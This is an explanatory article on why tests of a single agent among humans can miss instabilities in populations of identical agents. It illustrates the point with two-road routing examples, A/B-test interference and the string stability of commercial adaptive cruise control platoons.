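# Why safety tests in mixed populations miss instabilities among many AI agents

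## What a test among humans measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a system that acts on its own in response to what it observes. The term covers a cruise controller that keeps a set gap to the car ahead, a program that sets prices for a shop, and a language model that can use tools such as a web browser. Developers usually test an agent alone or among humans, because it will first be released among humans. The first automated car in a city, for example, drives among human drivers. But if the agent sells well, it may end up working mostly among agents like itself, and a good record among humans may not carry over.

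A mixed-population test puts one or a few agents among participants who are mostly humans or agents of other types. In a uniform population, at the other extreme, all participants are copies of one agent or run the same model. The two differ in the agent share, p, which is the fraction of participants that are agents of the type under test. Traffic researchers call it the penetration rate.

### From a few agents to all of them

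Let Y(p) be an agent's average outcome, such as its travel time, profit or accident rate, when agents make up a share p of the population. A test with one agent among hundreds of people estimates Y near p = 0, but a decision about wide deployment depends on Y near p = 1. Repeating the test makes the estimate near p = 0 more precise without providing any information about Y near p = 1.

Measurements of Y at small p support predictions at large p in only two cases. The first is that the agents do not affect one another, which makes Y a flat line. The second is that the tester already knows the form of Y from elsewhere, so that a few measurements at small p fix the whole curve.

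Statisticians call it interference when one participant's outcome depends on what others do or what treatment they get. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) gives the example of vaccines, which also benefit others because people who get one may pass on the disease less. A blood-pressure pill doesn't cause interference, since it works the same whether or not the neighbours take it.

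Web companies often face this problem when they try a feature on some users (an A/B test) before deciding whether to launch it to everyone. Early experiments typically treat fewer than 10% of users, according to *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026). In *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Trencséni (2026) simulated a social network where users post more when their friends do, and computed how much an A/B test can underestimate the effect of a full launch. Suppose a feature directly adds one post per user, and each user adds another half a post whenever all of their friends post one more. After a full launch, the increase per user is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to two posts. The A/B test measures only about one, because the extra posts that spread through friends reach both groups of users alike and cancel when one group is subtracted from the other. With a peer influence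 of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the test measures about a tenth of the launch effect. Running the test longer does not help, because the difference between the groups settles early, while the effect of a full launch would still be growing.

Knowing the form of the curve would make it much easier to predict the effect of a full rollout from a partial one. Companies often release a feature in steps, say to 1, 2, 5, 10 and then 20% of users. Cortez and colleagues prove that if people influence one another only through small groups, the population's average outcome is a low-degree polynomial in the share of users who have the feature, so measurements from a few early steps are enough to estimate the outcome at 100%. But this assumption generally excludes thresholds, where little happens until enough neighbours have the feature, as well as saturation. Excluding thresholds is a problem for safety testing,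 because instabilities often begin at one. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) points out that even when the assumption holds, the estimate has "prohibitively high variance" if the polynomial is not a straight line and few people have the feature.

### Two roads and 200 drivers

Suppose 200 people drive to the same town every morning. The main road always takes 30 minutes. The side road takes 20 + n/10 minutes with n cars on it. Everyone uses the main road out of habit. Then one driver gets a navigation agent, which picks whichever road was quicker yesterday. Every day of the test, it chooses the side road and arrives in 20.1 minutes, which saves the driver about 10 minutes.

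If all 200 drivers have the same agent, they switch roads together every day and never settle. Yesterday the side road was empty and would have taken 20 minutes, so today all 200 cars take it and the trip lasts 40 minutes. The main road would have taken 30, so tomorrow everyone goes back to it. That leaves the side road empty again, and the day after that they all return to it. Their average trip is 35 minutes, five minutes longer than before anyone had an agent.

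The cases in between follow from the same arithmetic, if the remaining humans stay on the main road:

| Agents among 200 drivers | Agents' travel time (minutes) | Average over all drivers (minutes) | From day to day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 | 29.95 | steady |
| 20 | 22 | 29.2 | steady |
| 50 | 25 | 28.75 | steady |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | steady, both roads equal |
| 150 | 35 and 30 in turn | 31.9 | all agents switch daily |
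| 200 | 40 and 30 in turn | 35 | all agents switch daily |

With up to 100 agents, Y(p) is exactly 20 + 20p. A careful tester who raised the share of agents from 0.5% to 10% to 40% would find a straight line and extend it to 40 minutes at p = 1. That figure is correct on alternate days but wrong for the average, and it does not reveal the switching. Comparing agents directly with humans is more misleading. With 20 agents on the road, the agents are 8 minutes faster than the humans, although giving everyone an agent slows everyone by 5 minutes.

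The problem comes from the agent's response rule, which is the full description of how it acts in each situation. A different agent might take the side road at random, one day in four. Alone among humans it averages 27.5 minutes, so a mixed-population test would rank it well below the agent that follows yesterday's times. In uniform populations the ranking reverses, and the random agent does far better. About 50 of the 200 cars use the side road on a given day, and the average trip takes about 28.8 minutes, which is also shorter than the humans' average when they drove by habit.

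Traffic engineers have seen the same switching in much larger models. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* traces oscillations in a city simulation to a planner that moved every re-routed trip onto the faster of two routes. The remedy was to re-route a smaller percentage of trips. According to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), identical prediction strategies also lead to cycles or unused capacity in the minority game, a standard model in which players choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win.

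On real road networks, the effect of a navigation service can change with adoption in several ways. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) fed route recommendations from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom into traffic simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, raising adoption from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Drivers without the service took imperfect versions of the fastest route. In heavy traffic in Rome, Bing Maps reduced carbon dioxide emissions most at 20% adoption, but at high adoption it raised them 9.1% above the level with no adoption. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19 to 22%. The likely reason is that the recommended routes converged on major roads, which were already busy in Rome but had room to spare in Milan. A test at low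 adoption would have given good results in both cities, and in Milan those results would have been a fair guide to higher adoption for some of the services.

### Averages, stability and rare failures

A mixed-population test can be wrong about the average outcome, as in the examples so far. It can also be wrong about stability over time, even when it gets the average right. With 200 agents on the two roads, the side road carries 200 cars one day and none the next. Its average is 100 cars a day, the number at which both roads take 30 minutes, so anyone who looked only at average flows would conclude that the traffic was in balance.

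Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, proved something close to this for a broad family of learning rules. In their model, a large population repeatedly splits between two roads, and each player shifts towards the road that has been faster so far. Once total demand passes a threshold, the split stops converging. It can cycle, and as demand grows further it becomes chaotic unless the two roads are exactly alike. The average split over time still converges to the equilibrium.

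Delay is a common source of such swings. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, modelled drivers who choose between two roads using outdated travel times. A small imbalance dies away if the delay is short, but beyond a critical delay it grows with each swing until both roads jam. The team then simulated a street grid in which only some drivers received the information and the rest chose at random. When the information was old, the grid could carry more traffic with some drivers uninformed than with all of them informed, but when it was nearly current, every reduction in the informed share made things worse. Adding more agents of the same kind can therefore stabilize or destabilize a system, and which effect occurs may depend on how often the data are refreshed.

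The size of rare failures is even harder to estimate from a small test. Suppose each agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day. If 200 agents break down independently, three or more will fail on the same day about once in 900 days. If they all break down for the same reason, such as an error in a map they share, all 200 will fail together about once in 1,000 days. Each agent fails at the same rate in both cases, so a test of one agent cannot distinguish them, however long it runs.

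### Agent share and number of agents

Some failures depend on the agents' share of the population and others on their number. In the two-road example, the switching starts once there are more than 100 agents, however many humans stay on the main road. In a town with 1,000 drivers and the same two roads, that is just over 10% of drivers. If the side road's capacity grew in proportion to the number of drivers, the threshold would stay at half the drivers, and share would be the right measure.

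In Bielawski and colleagues' model, every player uses the same learning rule, so the share stays at 100% and only the demand varies. Small populations converge, but large ones do not. Trencséni finds that size also matters in networks where a few users have very many friends. The best-connected users gain friends as the network grows, so a level of peer influence that dies out in a small network can grow without limit in a larger one with the same average number of friends. The simplest example is a line of cars, where whether a slowdown shrinks or grows as it passes back from car to car (string stability) matters more the longer the line is.

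In a city where nearly every car runs the same software, the automated cars are numerous and make up most of the traffic. Neither a small laboratory test nor a trial among human drivers reproduces both conditions. In a laboratory test of ten copies of an agent, the copies are the whole population, but there are few of them. A trial of a thousand automated cars in a city of a million drivers includes many agents, but they make up only about 0.1% of the drivers.

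### The concern for AI agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation although these systems will soon interact. One of the seven risk factors they list is "destabilising dynamics", which arise when agents adapt to one another. One form is the feedback loop, in which each agent's action changes the situation for the others, whose reactions affect the first agent in turn and can amplify or damp the original change. Their historical example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Another form is the phase transition, in which a small change, such as the arrival of a few more agents,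 abruptly alters how the whole system behaves. The 101st agent in the two-road example is a simplified case of this.

Hammond and colleagues give another reason to expect high agent shares. Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can do it, so a vast number of seemingly diverse agents may rely on a handful of models for their decisions. Fifty companies could each deploy a different product, and the resulting population of agents could still be nearly uniform. This also makes p hard to measure, since a tester who counts brands will underestimate it.

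Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, warn of failures that emerge between agents of different organisations and that no single organisation's controls can address. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, propose a boundary beyond which a group of language models becomes unstable even if each model is well behaved, but their framework is conceptual and has not yet been tested in experiments. In *Agentic Microphysics*, a later paper by much the same team, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) concede that a list of risks is not enough to determine whether a given risk appears only above some population size.

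The evidence from advanced systems is thin. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of early 2025, and they note that most research on destabilising dynamics has used small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, later had populations of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads in a game much like the one above. When one added sentence warned that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In 24 groups that mixed agents with people, the imbalance grew with the share of agents, and the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 humans, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the humans 44, but total travel time was still lower than in the all-agent population.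 The game is small, but the result suggests that humans in a mixed group can partly offset the agents' shared mistake, so the mistake would look milder in a mixed-population test than it would be among agents alone.

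## Phantom jams and how a line of cars amplifies a small slowdown

The people in Ezaki and colleagues' game could take a second road, but drivers in a single lane can only follow the car ahead. When many drivers do this at once, they can produce a phantom jam, a stop-and-go wave that forms without an accident, a bottleneck or any other visible cause.

### Jams on a ring

Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 m long, so each car and the gap ahead of it took up about 10 m. The drivers set off with nearly equal spacing at about 30 km/h. Their only instructions were to follow the car ahead safely and to try to keep their speed. Traffic flowed smoothly for a while, then small differences in spacing appeared and grew until several cars had to stop for a moment. After three minutes there was a jam of five cars, while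 the cars outside it drove at about 40 km/h. The jam travelled backwards around the ring at roughly 20 km/h because cars left at its front and joined at its back. Jams on real highways move backwards at about the same speed. A run with 23 cars gave the same result.

The team had chosen the number of cars using a mathematical model in which smooth flow becomes unstable above a critical density. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) measured this density in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* by running between 10 and 40 cars on a 314 m ring inside a baseball stadium. Traffic stayed smooth with up to 25 cars, and jams appeared from 28. At those densities and a speed of 40 km/h, cars pass a fixed point about 1.0 to 1.1 seconds apart. The corresponding time at the critical density on a Japanese expressway, where free traffic moves three times as fast, is about 1.2 seconds,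 so the ring seems to be a fair model of the road in this respect.

Driving style mattered as well as density. On the first of the two days, the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speed fluctuations did not increase with the number of cars, even with 40 on the track. The team left most of that day out of its analysis because the drivers did not seem to be aiming for the target speed. That was reasonable for measuring a critical density, but the excluded sessions suggest that a different way of following can keep the same track free of growing waves.

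So human drivers can amplify disturbances too, and a tester cannot assume that they would steady the traffic around an automated car. The tester needs to know how much a given driver or controller amplifies a disturbance, which can be found for a simple controller with a short calculation.

### The gain of one car

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap to the car ahead. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, describe a commercial system with this response rule:

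acceleration = k1 × (gap − standstill gap − T × speed) + k2 × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The time gap T is the number of seconds a car, at its present speed, takes to cover the distance to the car ahead, not counting the standstill gap that remains when traffic has stopped. With a standstill gap of 10 m and T = 1.5 seconds, a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) aims for a gap of 47.5 m. The constant k1 sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k2 sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead.

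A platoon is a line of cars in one lane, each following the one ahead. When a platoon travelling at constant speed is slightly disturbed, the leading car's speed deviates from that constant by u, its follower's speed deviates by w, and the gap between them deviates from its original size by h. The gap changes at the rate u − w, and the rule gives the follower's acceleration as k1(h − Tw) + k2(u − w).

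The Laplace transform, a standard tool for such equations, replaces "rate of change" with multiplication by a variable s. The two statements become

s·h = u − w

s·w = k1(h − Tw) + k2(u − w)

Substituting h = (u − w)/s into the second line, multiplying by s and collecting terms gives the transfer function, the ratio of the follower's fluctuation to the leader's:

w/u = (k2·s + k1) / (s² + (k1·T + k2)s + k1)

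If the leader's speed swings regularly with angular frequency ω (2π divided by the period), the follower's speed soon swings with the same frequency. Setting s = iω, where i is the square root of −1, turns the ratio into a complex number. Its magnitude is the gain, the size of the follower's swing divided by the size of the leader's:

gain² = (k1² + k2²ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1·T + k2)²ω²)

For a platoon of identical cars, string stability (disturbances do not grow from car to car) means a gain of at most 1 at every frequency, so the numerator must never exceed the denominator. After expanding the squares, k1² and k2²ω² cancel on both sides. Dividing what remains by k1·ω² leaves

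k1·T² + 2·k2·T + ω²/k1 ≥ 2

The last term on the left helps when the fluctuation is fast and vanishes when it is very slow. Slow fluctuations are therefore the hardest to damp, and the platoon is string stable only if

k1·T² + 2·k2·T ≥ 2

The standstill gap does not appear in the stability condition, so leaving more room between stopped cars does not improve stability. *Delayed car-following dynamics for human and robotic drivers* (Orosz, Moehlis and Bullo, 2011) derives the equivalent condition for a broad class of following rules. It also shows that a long open road and a large ring lead to the same condition, which supports using ring experiments to study highways.

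### Steady behind one car, unstable in a line

A single car following a leader at constant speed returns to its proper gap and speed if both roots of s² + (k1·T + k2)s + k1 have negative real parts, which they always do when k1, k2 and T are positive. Every such controller therefore passes a test behind a steady leader, even if a platoon of its copies would be unstable.

Suppose k1 = 0.2, k2 = 0.2 and T = 1.5 seconds. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use these values, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, to illustrate an unstable system. Without the delay, the left side of the condition is 0.2 × 2.25 + 2 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.05, about half of what string stability requires. Behind a leader driving at a steady speed, though, a car pushed off its proper gap corrects most of the error within ten seconds.

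Behind a leader whose speed varies, the result depends on the period of the variation:

| Period of the fluctuation (seconds) | Gain of one car | Size after 7 cars | Size after 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 1.09 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 21 | 1.12 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 14.4 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

The gain peaks at about 1.12, for speed swings with a period of about 21 seconds. At that period, each follower's speed swings only 12% more than that of the car ahead, but the increases compound down the line. If the leader's speed varies by 1 km/h in either direction, the seventh follower's varies by 2.2 km/h and the twentieth's by 10 km/h.

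A brief touch of the brakes combines fast and slow fluctuations in speed. The first few cars filter out the fast ones, but the slow ones keep growing as they pass down the line. Someone watching the second or third car may therefore see smoother motion than the leader's and wrongly conclude that the line absorbs disturbances.

A small test can be a good guide here if it measures the gain. Because all the cars follow the same rule, a tester can measure the gain of one car behind a leader who varies speed on purpose, then compound it over the whole line. The measurement has to be precise, because a slowdown grows 6.7 times over 20 cars with a gain of 1.10 and almost 14 times with a gain of 1.14. A test that only records whether the car keeps a safe distance, or whether its passengers are comfortable, would probably miss a 12% overshoot.

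A test with a small group of identical cars can also miss the instability. Orosz and colleagues give a stability condition for rings with any number of cars. With the values of the example and the same spacing per car, smooth flow is stable with up to five cars and unstable with six or more, so a tester who ran five cars around a track would see them settle down every time. A wave has to fit around the ring a whole number of times, so a short ring has room only for short waves, which pass each car quickly and die out. Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, find the same pattern in a model of human drivers. As they increase the number of cars from 3 to 500, the range of driver settings that gives stable flow shrinks towards the range in which the gain never exceeds 1.

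### Why a longer gap helps and delay hurts

A follower overshoots because its gap shrinks too much while it is still reacting. Suppose the car ahead in the example drops suddenly from 25 to 23 m/s. The follower's target gap is 3 m shorter at the lower speed (1.5 seconds × 2 m/s), but it loses 4.2 m in the roughly 4.6 seconds it needs to slow to 23 m/s. To get the extra 1.2 m back, it must drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while, and its speed falls to about 22.7 m/s. The next car back then has to respond to a drop of 2.3 m/s instead of 2.

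With a longer time gap, the distance to the leader can shrink more before the follower has to drop below the leader's speed. With k1 and k2 at 0.2, the platoon becomes string stable once T reaches about 2.3 seconds. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues simulated nine cars with k1 and k2 at 0.5. With a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the cars overshot both when the leader braked and when it sped up again. With a time gap of 3.2 seconds, each car responded more smoothly than the one ahead.

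A longer time gap, T, reduces road capacity. At 90 km/h, with 5 m cars and a 10 m standstill gap, a lane carries about 1,710 cars an hour when T is 1.5 seconds and about 1,230 when T is 2.3 seconds. A controller with a short gap may look better in a mixed-population test because it leaves less empty road in front of the car, but do worse when every car uses it.

The other remedy is for cars to react more strongly. In the example, raising k2 from 0.2 to about 0.52 would make the platoon string stable at the original time gap. Delay limits how far this can go, because the gap keeps shrinking at the full difference in speed until the car reacts, and the car then acts on old information. Orosz and colleagues put typical delays at 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for human drivers and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for computer-controlled cars.

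If the whole response in the example is delayed by 0.2 seconds, the peak gain rises from 1.12 to about 1.155, and the growth over 20 cars rises from a factor of 10 to about 18. With a delay of half a second, the peak gain is about 1.24, and the growth in the linear model is more than a factor of 70.

Human drivers sense their own speed immediately but react late to the car ahead. In this case, the results of Orosz and colleagues imply that slow waves die out only if k1·T² + 2·k2·T exceeds 2 + 2·k1·T·τ, where τ is the reaction delay in seconds. With k1 = 0.2 and T = 1.5, a one-second delay raises the threshold from 2 to 2.6. Delay can also make short, fast waves the first to grow, which does not happen without delay.

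Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, work out how closely automated cars can follow one another when the delay is uncertain but never longer than τ. To guarantee string stability, they keep the condition k1·T² + 2·k2·T ≥ 2 and add an upper limit on the strength of the reaction, k1·T + k2 ≤ 1/(2τ). The first condition requires k1·T + k2 to be greater than 1/T, so both can hold only if 1/T is less than 1/(2τ), which means that the time gap T must be more than twice the longest possible delay. A car that may react up to half a second late therefore needs a time gap of more than one second, whatever values its designers choose for k1 and k2. If cars also receive the acceleration of the car ahead by radio, the time gap can be reduced to nearly half that minimum.

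### Where the linear model stops holding

The growth in the table cannot continue forever, because a car cannot go slower than zero. In a platoon at 90 km/h, a 21-second fluctuation of 9 km/h at the front would grow to 90 km/h by the twentieth follower and bring that car to a standstill. The linear model no longer applies beyond that point, so it gives the conditions under which a jam begins to form but not the jam's eventual size. On Sugiyama and colleagues' ring, the jam stopped growing at about five cars and then kept its size and speed.

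Limits on braking can also make matters worse. If the leader's speed rises and falls by 1 m/s around its average every 21 seconds, the twentieth follower has to brake at up to 3 m/s². That is nearly twice the desired deceleration of 1.67 m/s² in one of the driver models used in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2014). A controller that isn't allowed to brake that hard lets the gap shrink even further, and the driver may have to take over.

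Some adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems work only above a minimum speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven commercial systems and found all of them string unstable. Four of the cars had ACC that did not operate below 25 mph (40 km/h). In a jam, such cars return to human control, so they are no longer identical agents, and predicting the traffic from then on also requires a model of the drivers.

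Human drivers fit the linear model less well than controllers do. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people drive in a line along a 3.2 km stretch of open road in Hefei, China, behind a leader who held an almost constant speed. Fluctuations grew towards the back of the line, where speeds in some runs varied by more than 20 km/h. The increase from one car to the next stayed roughly constant or shrank along the line, whereas four standard models predicted that it would keep getting larger. One reason may be that people do not keep a fixed gap. One driver let the gap widen from about 15 m to more than 30 m while travelling at a nearly constant 25 km/h. When the team let the preferred gap vary at random in the models, the simulated growth followed a pattern similar to that in the experiment.

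Fluctuations that grow along a line of human drivers are weaker evidence of amplification than they may seem, because every driver adds new ones. Even if each driver passed fluctuations on at their original size (a gain of exactly 1), the independent contributions would accumulate, and their total would grow with the square root of the number of cars. An automated car whose time gap is fixed in software does not add fluctuations in this way, so multiplying the gains of individual cars is a better approximation for a platoon of identical controllers than for a line of people.

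Whether a disturbance grows can depend on its size as well as its period. *Exciting traffic jams* (Orosz, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) studies a nonlinear model of 33 cars on a ring whose drivers react with a delay. Over a range of densities, smooth flow recovers from small disturbances, but a large enough one sets off a lasting stop-and-go wave. This effect becomes more robust as the delay gets longer. A platoon can therefore meet the linear condition and pass every test that uses gentle changes of speed, yet still jam after one driver brakes hard.

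## Commercial cruise control tested in pairs and in a platoon

The stability calculation starts from a known response rule, but carmakers do not publish the rules for their cruise control systems. To estimate them, Gunter and colleagues drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, one at a time, behind a car whose speed they controlled, and fitted a response rule to each. Then they drove seven cars of one model in a platoon and checked whether the pair tests had correctly predicted how the platoon would behave.

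### One car behind a leader

The leader drove four speed profiles while the test car followed with its ACC on, at either the shortest or the longest gap setting. In the first, the leader alternated between 55 and 49 mph, then 55 and 45 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In two others, it sped up and slowed down in steps of 5 mph, between 35 and 55 mph in one and between 65 and 75 mph in the other, with about a minute at each speed. In the last, it suddenly slowed by 6, 10, 15 or 20 mph, held the lower speed for five seconds and returned to 55 mph. Satellite receivers recorded both cars over more than 1,200 miles of driving.

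The long steady stretches show a car's target gap, and the changes of speed show how strongly it reacts. The team used the response rule from the previous section, with a delay of up to one second in sensing the car ahead. A program simulated the follower behind the recorded leader and adjusted the time gap T, the strengths k1 and k2, the delay and the standstill gap until the simulated speed matched the measured speed as closely as possible. Because such a search can end in a mediocre fit, the team ran it 100 times from different starting values and kept the best result.

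The fits were mostly close, with a typical speed error of 0.17 m/s for the best one. The worst error was for a hybrid that brakes much better than it accelerates, which a rule with equal strength in both directions cannot reproduce. In the sudden slowdowns, the hybrid's simulated gap was off by 8.5 m, or 12%.

All seven cars were string unstable at both settings, by a wide margin. Across the fits, k1 ranged from 0.015 to 0.064, k2 from 0.104 to 0.293, the time gap T from 0.72 to 2.20 seconds and the delay from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds. Even a hypothetical car with the largest k1, k2 and T from any of the fits would have a k1·T² + 2·k2·T of only 1.6, below the 2 required for string stability.

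The study's preprint gives values for each car that the team fitted to a smaller part of the data. In the table, the figure before each slash is for the shortest gap setting and the one after it is for the longest.

| Car | Time gap T (seconds) | k1 | k2 | k1·T² + 2·k2·T (stable from 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full-size sedan | 0.82 / 2.05 | 0.052 / 0.012 | 0.338 / 0.167 | 0.59 / 0.74 |
| B, compact sedan | 0.73 / 2.02 | 0.052 / 0.022 | 0.190 / 0.116 | 0.30 / 0.56 |
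| C, compact hybrid | 0.91 / 1.99 | 0.029 / 0.018 | 0.269 / 0.152 | 0.51 / 0.67 |
| D, compact SUV | 0.54 / 1.85 | 0.051 / 0.022 | 0.280 / 0.221 | 0.32 / 0.89 |
| E, compact SUV | 1.13 / 1.79 | 0.051 / 0.053 | 0.165 / 0.142 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| F, mid-size SUV | 0.70 / 1.73 | 0.071 / 0.041 | 0.191 / 0.164 | 0.30 / 0.69 |
| G, full-size SUV | 0.55 / 1.76 | 0.070 / 0.046 | 0.253 / 0.129 | 0.30 / 0.60 |

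The longest setting helps every car, but all of them remain far from 2 because they react so gently. With the strengths fitted at that setting, reaching 2 would require a time gap of 3.8 to 5.6 seconds, depending on the car, even with no delay. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), a review of theory and road tests, attributes the systems' slow response to manufacturers designing for individual comfort and smooth driving. If so, tuning a car for a pleasant ride behind one other car helps make a line of its copies unstable.

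### Seven copies in a line

For the platoon test, Gunter and colleagues used seven copies of car A, a common model with ACC on every version, all set to the shortest gap. An automated research vehicle led them at 50 mph and then braked quickly to 44 mph. Each car slowed more than the one ahead, and the 6 mph slowdown grew to 25 mph by the seventh car. That car dropped below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its ACC, and the system returned control to the driver.

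The team had also simulated this platoon with the rule fitted to car A. In the simulation, the seventh car slowed by 19 mph to about 31 mph, and its ACC would have stayed on. The pair tests therefore predicted that the slowdown would grow along the platoon, but underestimated how much. Assuming the same percentage growth at every car, the slowdown grew by about 18% per car in the simulation and at least 23% in the real platoon. This small error per car, compounded over seven cars, determined whether a driver had to take over.

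The pair data may have missed some of the growth for two reasons. The fitted models did worst on sudden slowdowns, and the platoon test began with one. The leader in the pair tests also never drove below 35 mph, so the team had little or no data for the speeds to which the last cars in the platoon slowed.

The team tested the other six models in platoons only in simulation. With the same 6 mph slowdown and the shortest setting, the simulated platoons of cars B, F and G had a collision at the seventh vehicle, and the platoon of car C had one at the eighth. The simulation left out automatic emergency braking, so these collisions are not forecasts. At the longest setting, the slowdown grew more gradually along the platoon for every model, but by the fifteenth car nearly all the simulated platoons had ended in a collision or the ACC had shut down.

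These lengths depend heavily on the data behind the fit. In the preprint, car C got through a platoon of 15 without trouble, while car F had problems in lines of more than four. The seventh copy of car A slowed only to about 33 mph, further from the real result than in the final version. In both versions, all the cars are string unstable. Pair data like these seem good enough to show that a slowdown will grow, but not to predict how many cars it takes before something goes wrong.

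A tester who checked only comfort and spacing could have passed all of these cars on the same recordings. If car A amplifies a slowdown by 23%, it slows by about 7.4 mph when the car ahead slows by 6 mph. A passenger would hardly notice the extra 1.4 mph, and the gap stays safe.

### An electric car that passes in a line of 15

Watching a platoon directly is not always a safer method than testing pairs. In an earlier study, Gunter and colleagues ran 18 pair tests with a 2015 luxury electric sedan and fitted the same rule without a delay. At the shortest setting, a time gap of 0.52 seconds, the car amplifies speed fluctuations with periods longer than about 18 seconds, by up to roughly 15% per car. At the longest setting, a time gap of 1.69 seconds, it amplifies only those with periods longer than about 53 seconds, by at most 4.5%.

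The team then simulated platoons behind a lead car that made a series of sudden slowdowns, each lasting five seconds. At the shortest setting, a line of 15 cars amplified the slowdowns. At the longest setting, the slowdowns shrank along all 15 cars and began to grow again only in lines of more than about 30. The fast part of each slowdown dies out first, while the slow part grows by at most 4.5% per car, so it takes many cars to become noticeable.

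If real cars behave like the fitted model, a tester who bought 15 of these sedans and braked in front of them would wrongly conclude that they absorb disturbances. Calculating the gain at every period from the pair data gives the correct answer and requires testing only one car. The platoon test is still needed to measure the size of the effect, because the pair data for car A were inadequate for that.

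This result also helps explain an apparent conflict between studies. Korbmacher and colleagues report that OpenACC, a public collection of car-following experiments, indicated that short gap settings make commercial ACC unstable and longer ones promote stability. Gunter and colleagues found instability at every setting. Both findings can be right if the longer settings damp most disturbances that occur in a short platoon but still amplify very slow ones.

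### Platoons on European test tracks and public roads

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested commercial ACC in longer and more varied lines of cars. In 2019 its researchers drove five cars from four manufacturers on a 5.7 km rural road at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden, and ten cars on a circular platform 300 m across at ZalaZONE in Hungary. Korbmacher and colleagues report clear signs of string instability in both tests. In Sweden the cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react, longer than human drivers typically take.

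The Swedish platoon shows that the instability can also appear in a line of different car models. Such a line amplifies slow fluctuations if most of its cars do. A tester worried about uniform populations therefore gains little protection by buying from several brands if they have all made the same choice between comfort and quick reactions.

*Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reanalysed these campaigns by splitting each platoon into pairs of neighbours and estimating a gain for each pair. The commercial systems were string unstable in this analysis too. When people drove the cars themselves in Sweden, 87.5% of the estimates were below 1, so human drivers mostly damped the fluctuations. In the ring experiments, by contrast, people created jams on their own, possibly because the cars were packed much more tightly. If the human drivers around an ACC car in a mixed-population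 test damp the fluctuations it amplifies, the traffic behind it will look calmer than it would in a line of ACC cars.

The same analysis found higher gains near the front of the platoons than further back. A pair test puts the car directly behind the leader, so the gain it measures may be too high for cars deep in a line. In the test of car A, the measured gain was too low instead, and it is hard to say in advance which error will be larger.

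Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knoop and colleagues (2019) drove a platoon of seven cars with ACC and lane centring almost 500 km on public roads. Other drivers kept cutting in, which made it difficult to keep the platoon together. Platoons of more than three or four cars were too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds began to oscillate. Such interruptions may hide string instability in normal use, because few ACC cars end up behind a long row of other ACC cars.

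It is not clear whether newer systems do better. Gunter and colleagues quote a 2003 study of three cars that already predicted "substantial overshoots" from the ACC systems then on sale. The 2025 review concludes that systems in commercial vehicles are still not string stable, but the latest road and track tests of such systems that it cites appeared in 2021, so it offers no direct evidence about models from 2024 to 2026. Carmakers can change a response rule with new software, so it is plausible either that these models have improved or that they have not.

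### Cars that exchange data by radio

An ordinary ACC car can detect that the car ahead is braking only after the gap or the difference in speed has begun to change. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio link over which cars share their speed and acceleration, so the follower can react almost at once. Milanés and Shladover (2014) tested both versions on the same four cars. According to Korbmacher and colleagues' summary, the platoon was string unstable with ordinary ACC and string stable with the radio link. The comparison is unusually clean because the only changes were to the information the cars received and the controller that used it.

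The radio link also allows shorter gaps. In tests by Bu and colleagues (2010), also covered in the review, it cut the time gap to 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds with normal ACC. Connecting each car only to the one directly ahead, rather than networking the whole platoon, may provide most of the benefit. Gong and colleagues (2019) found that this substantially improved stability.

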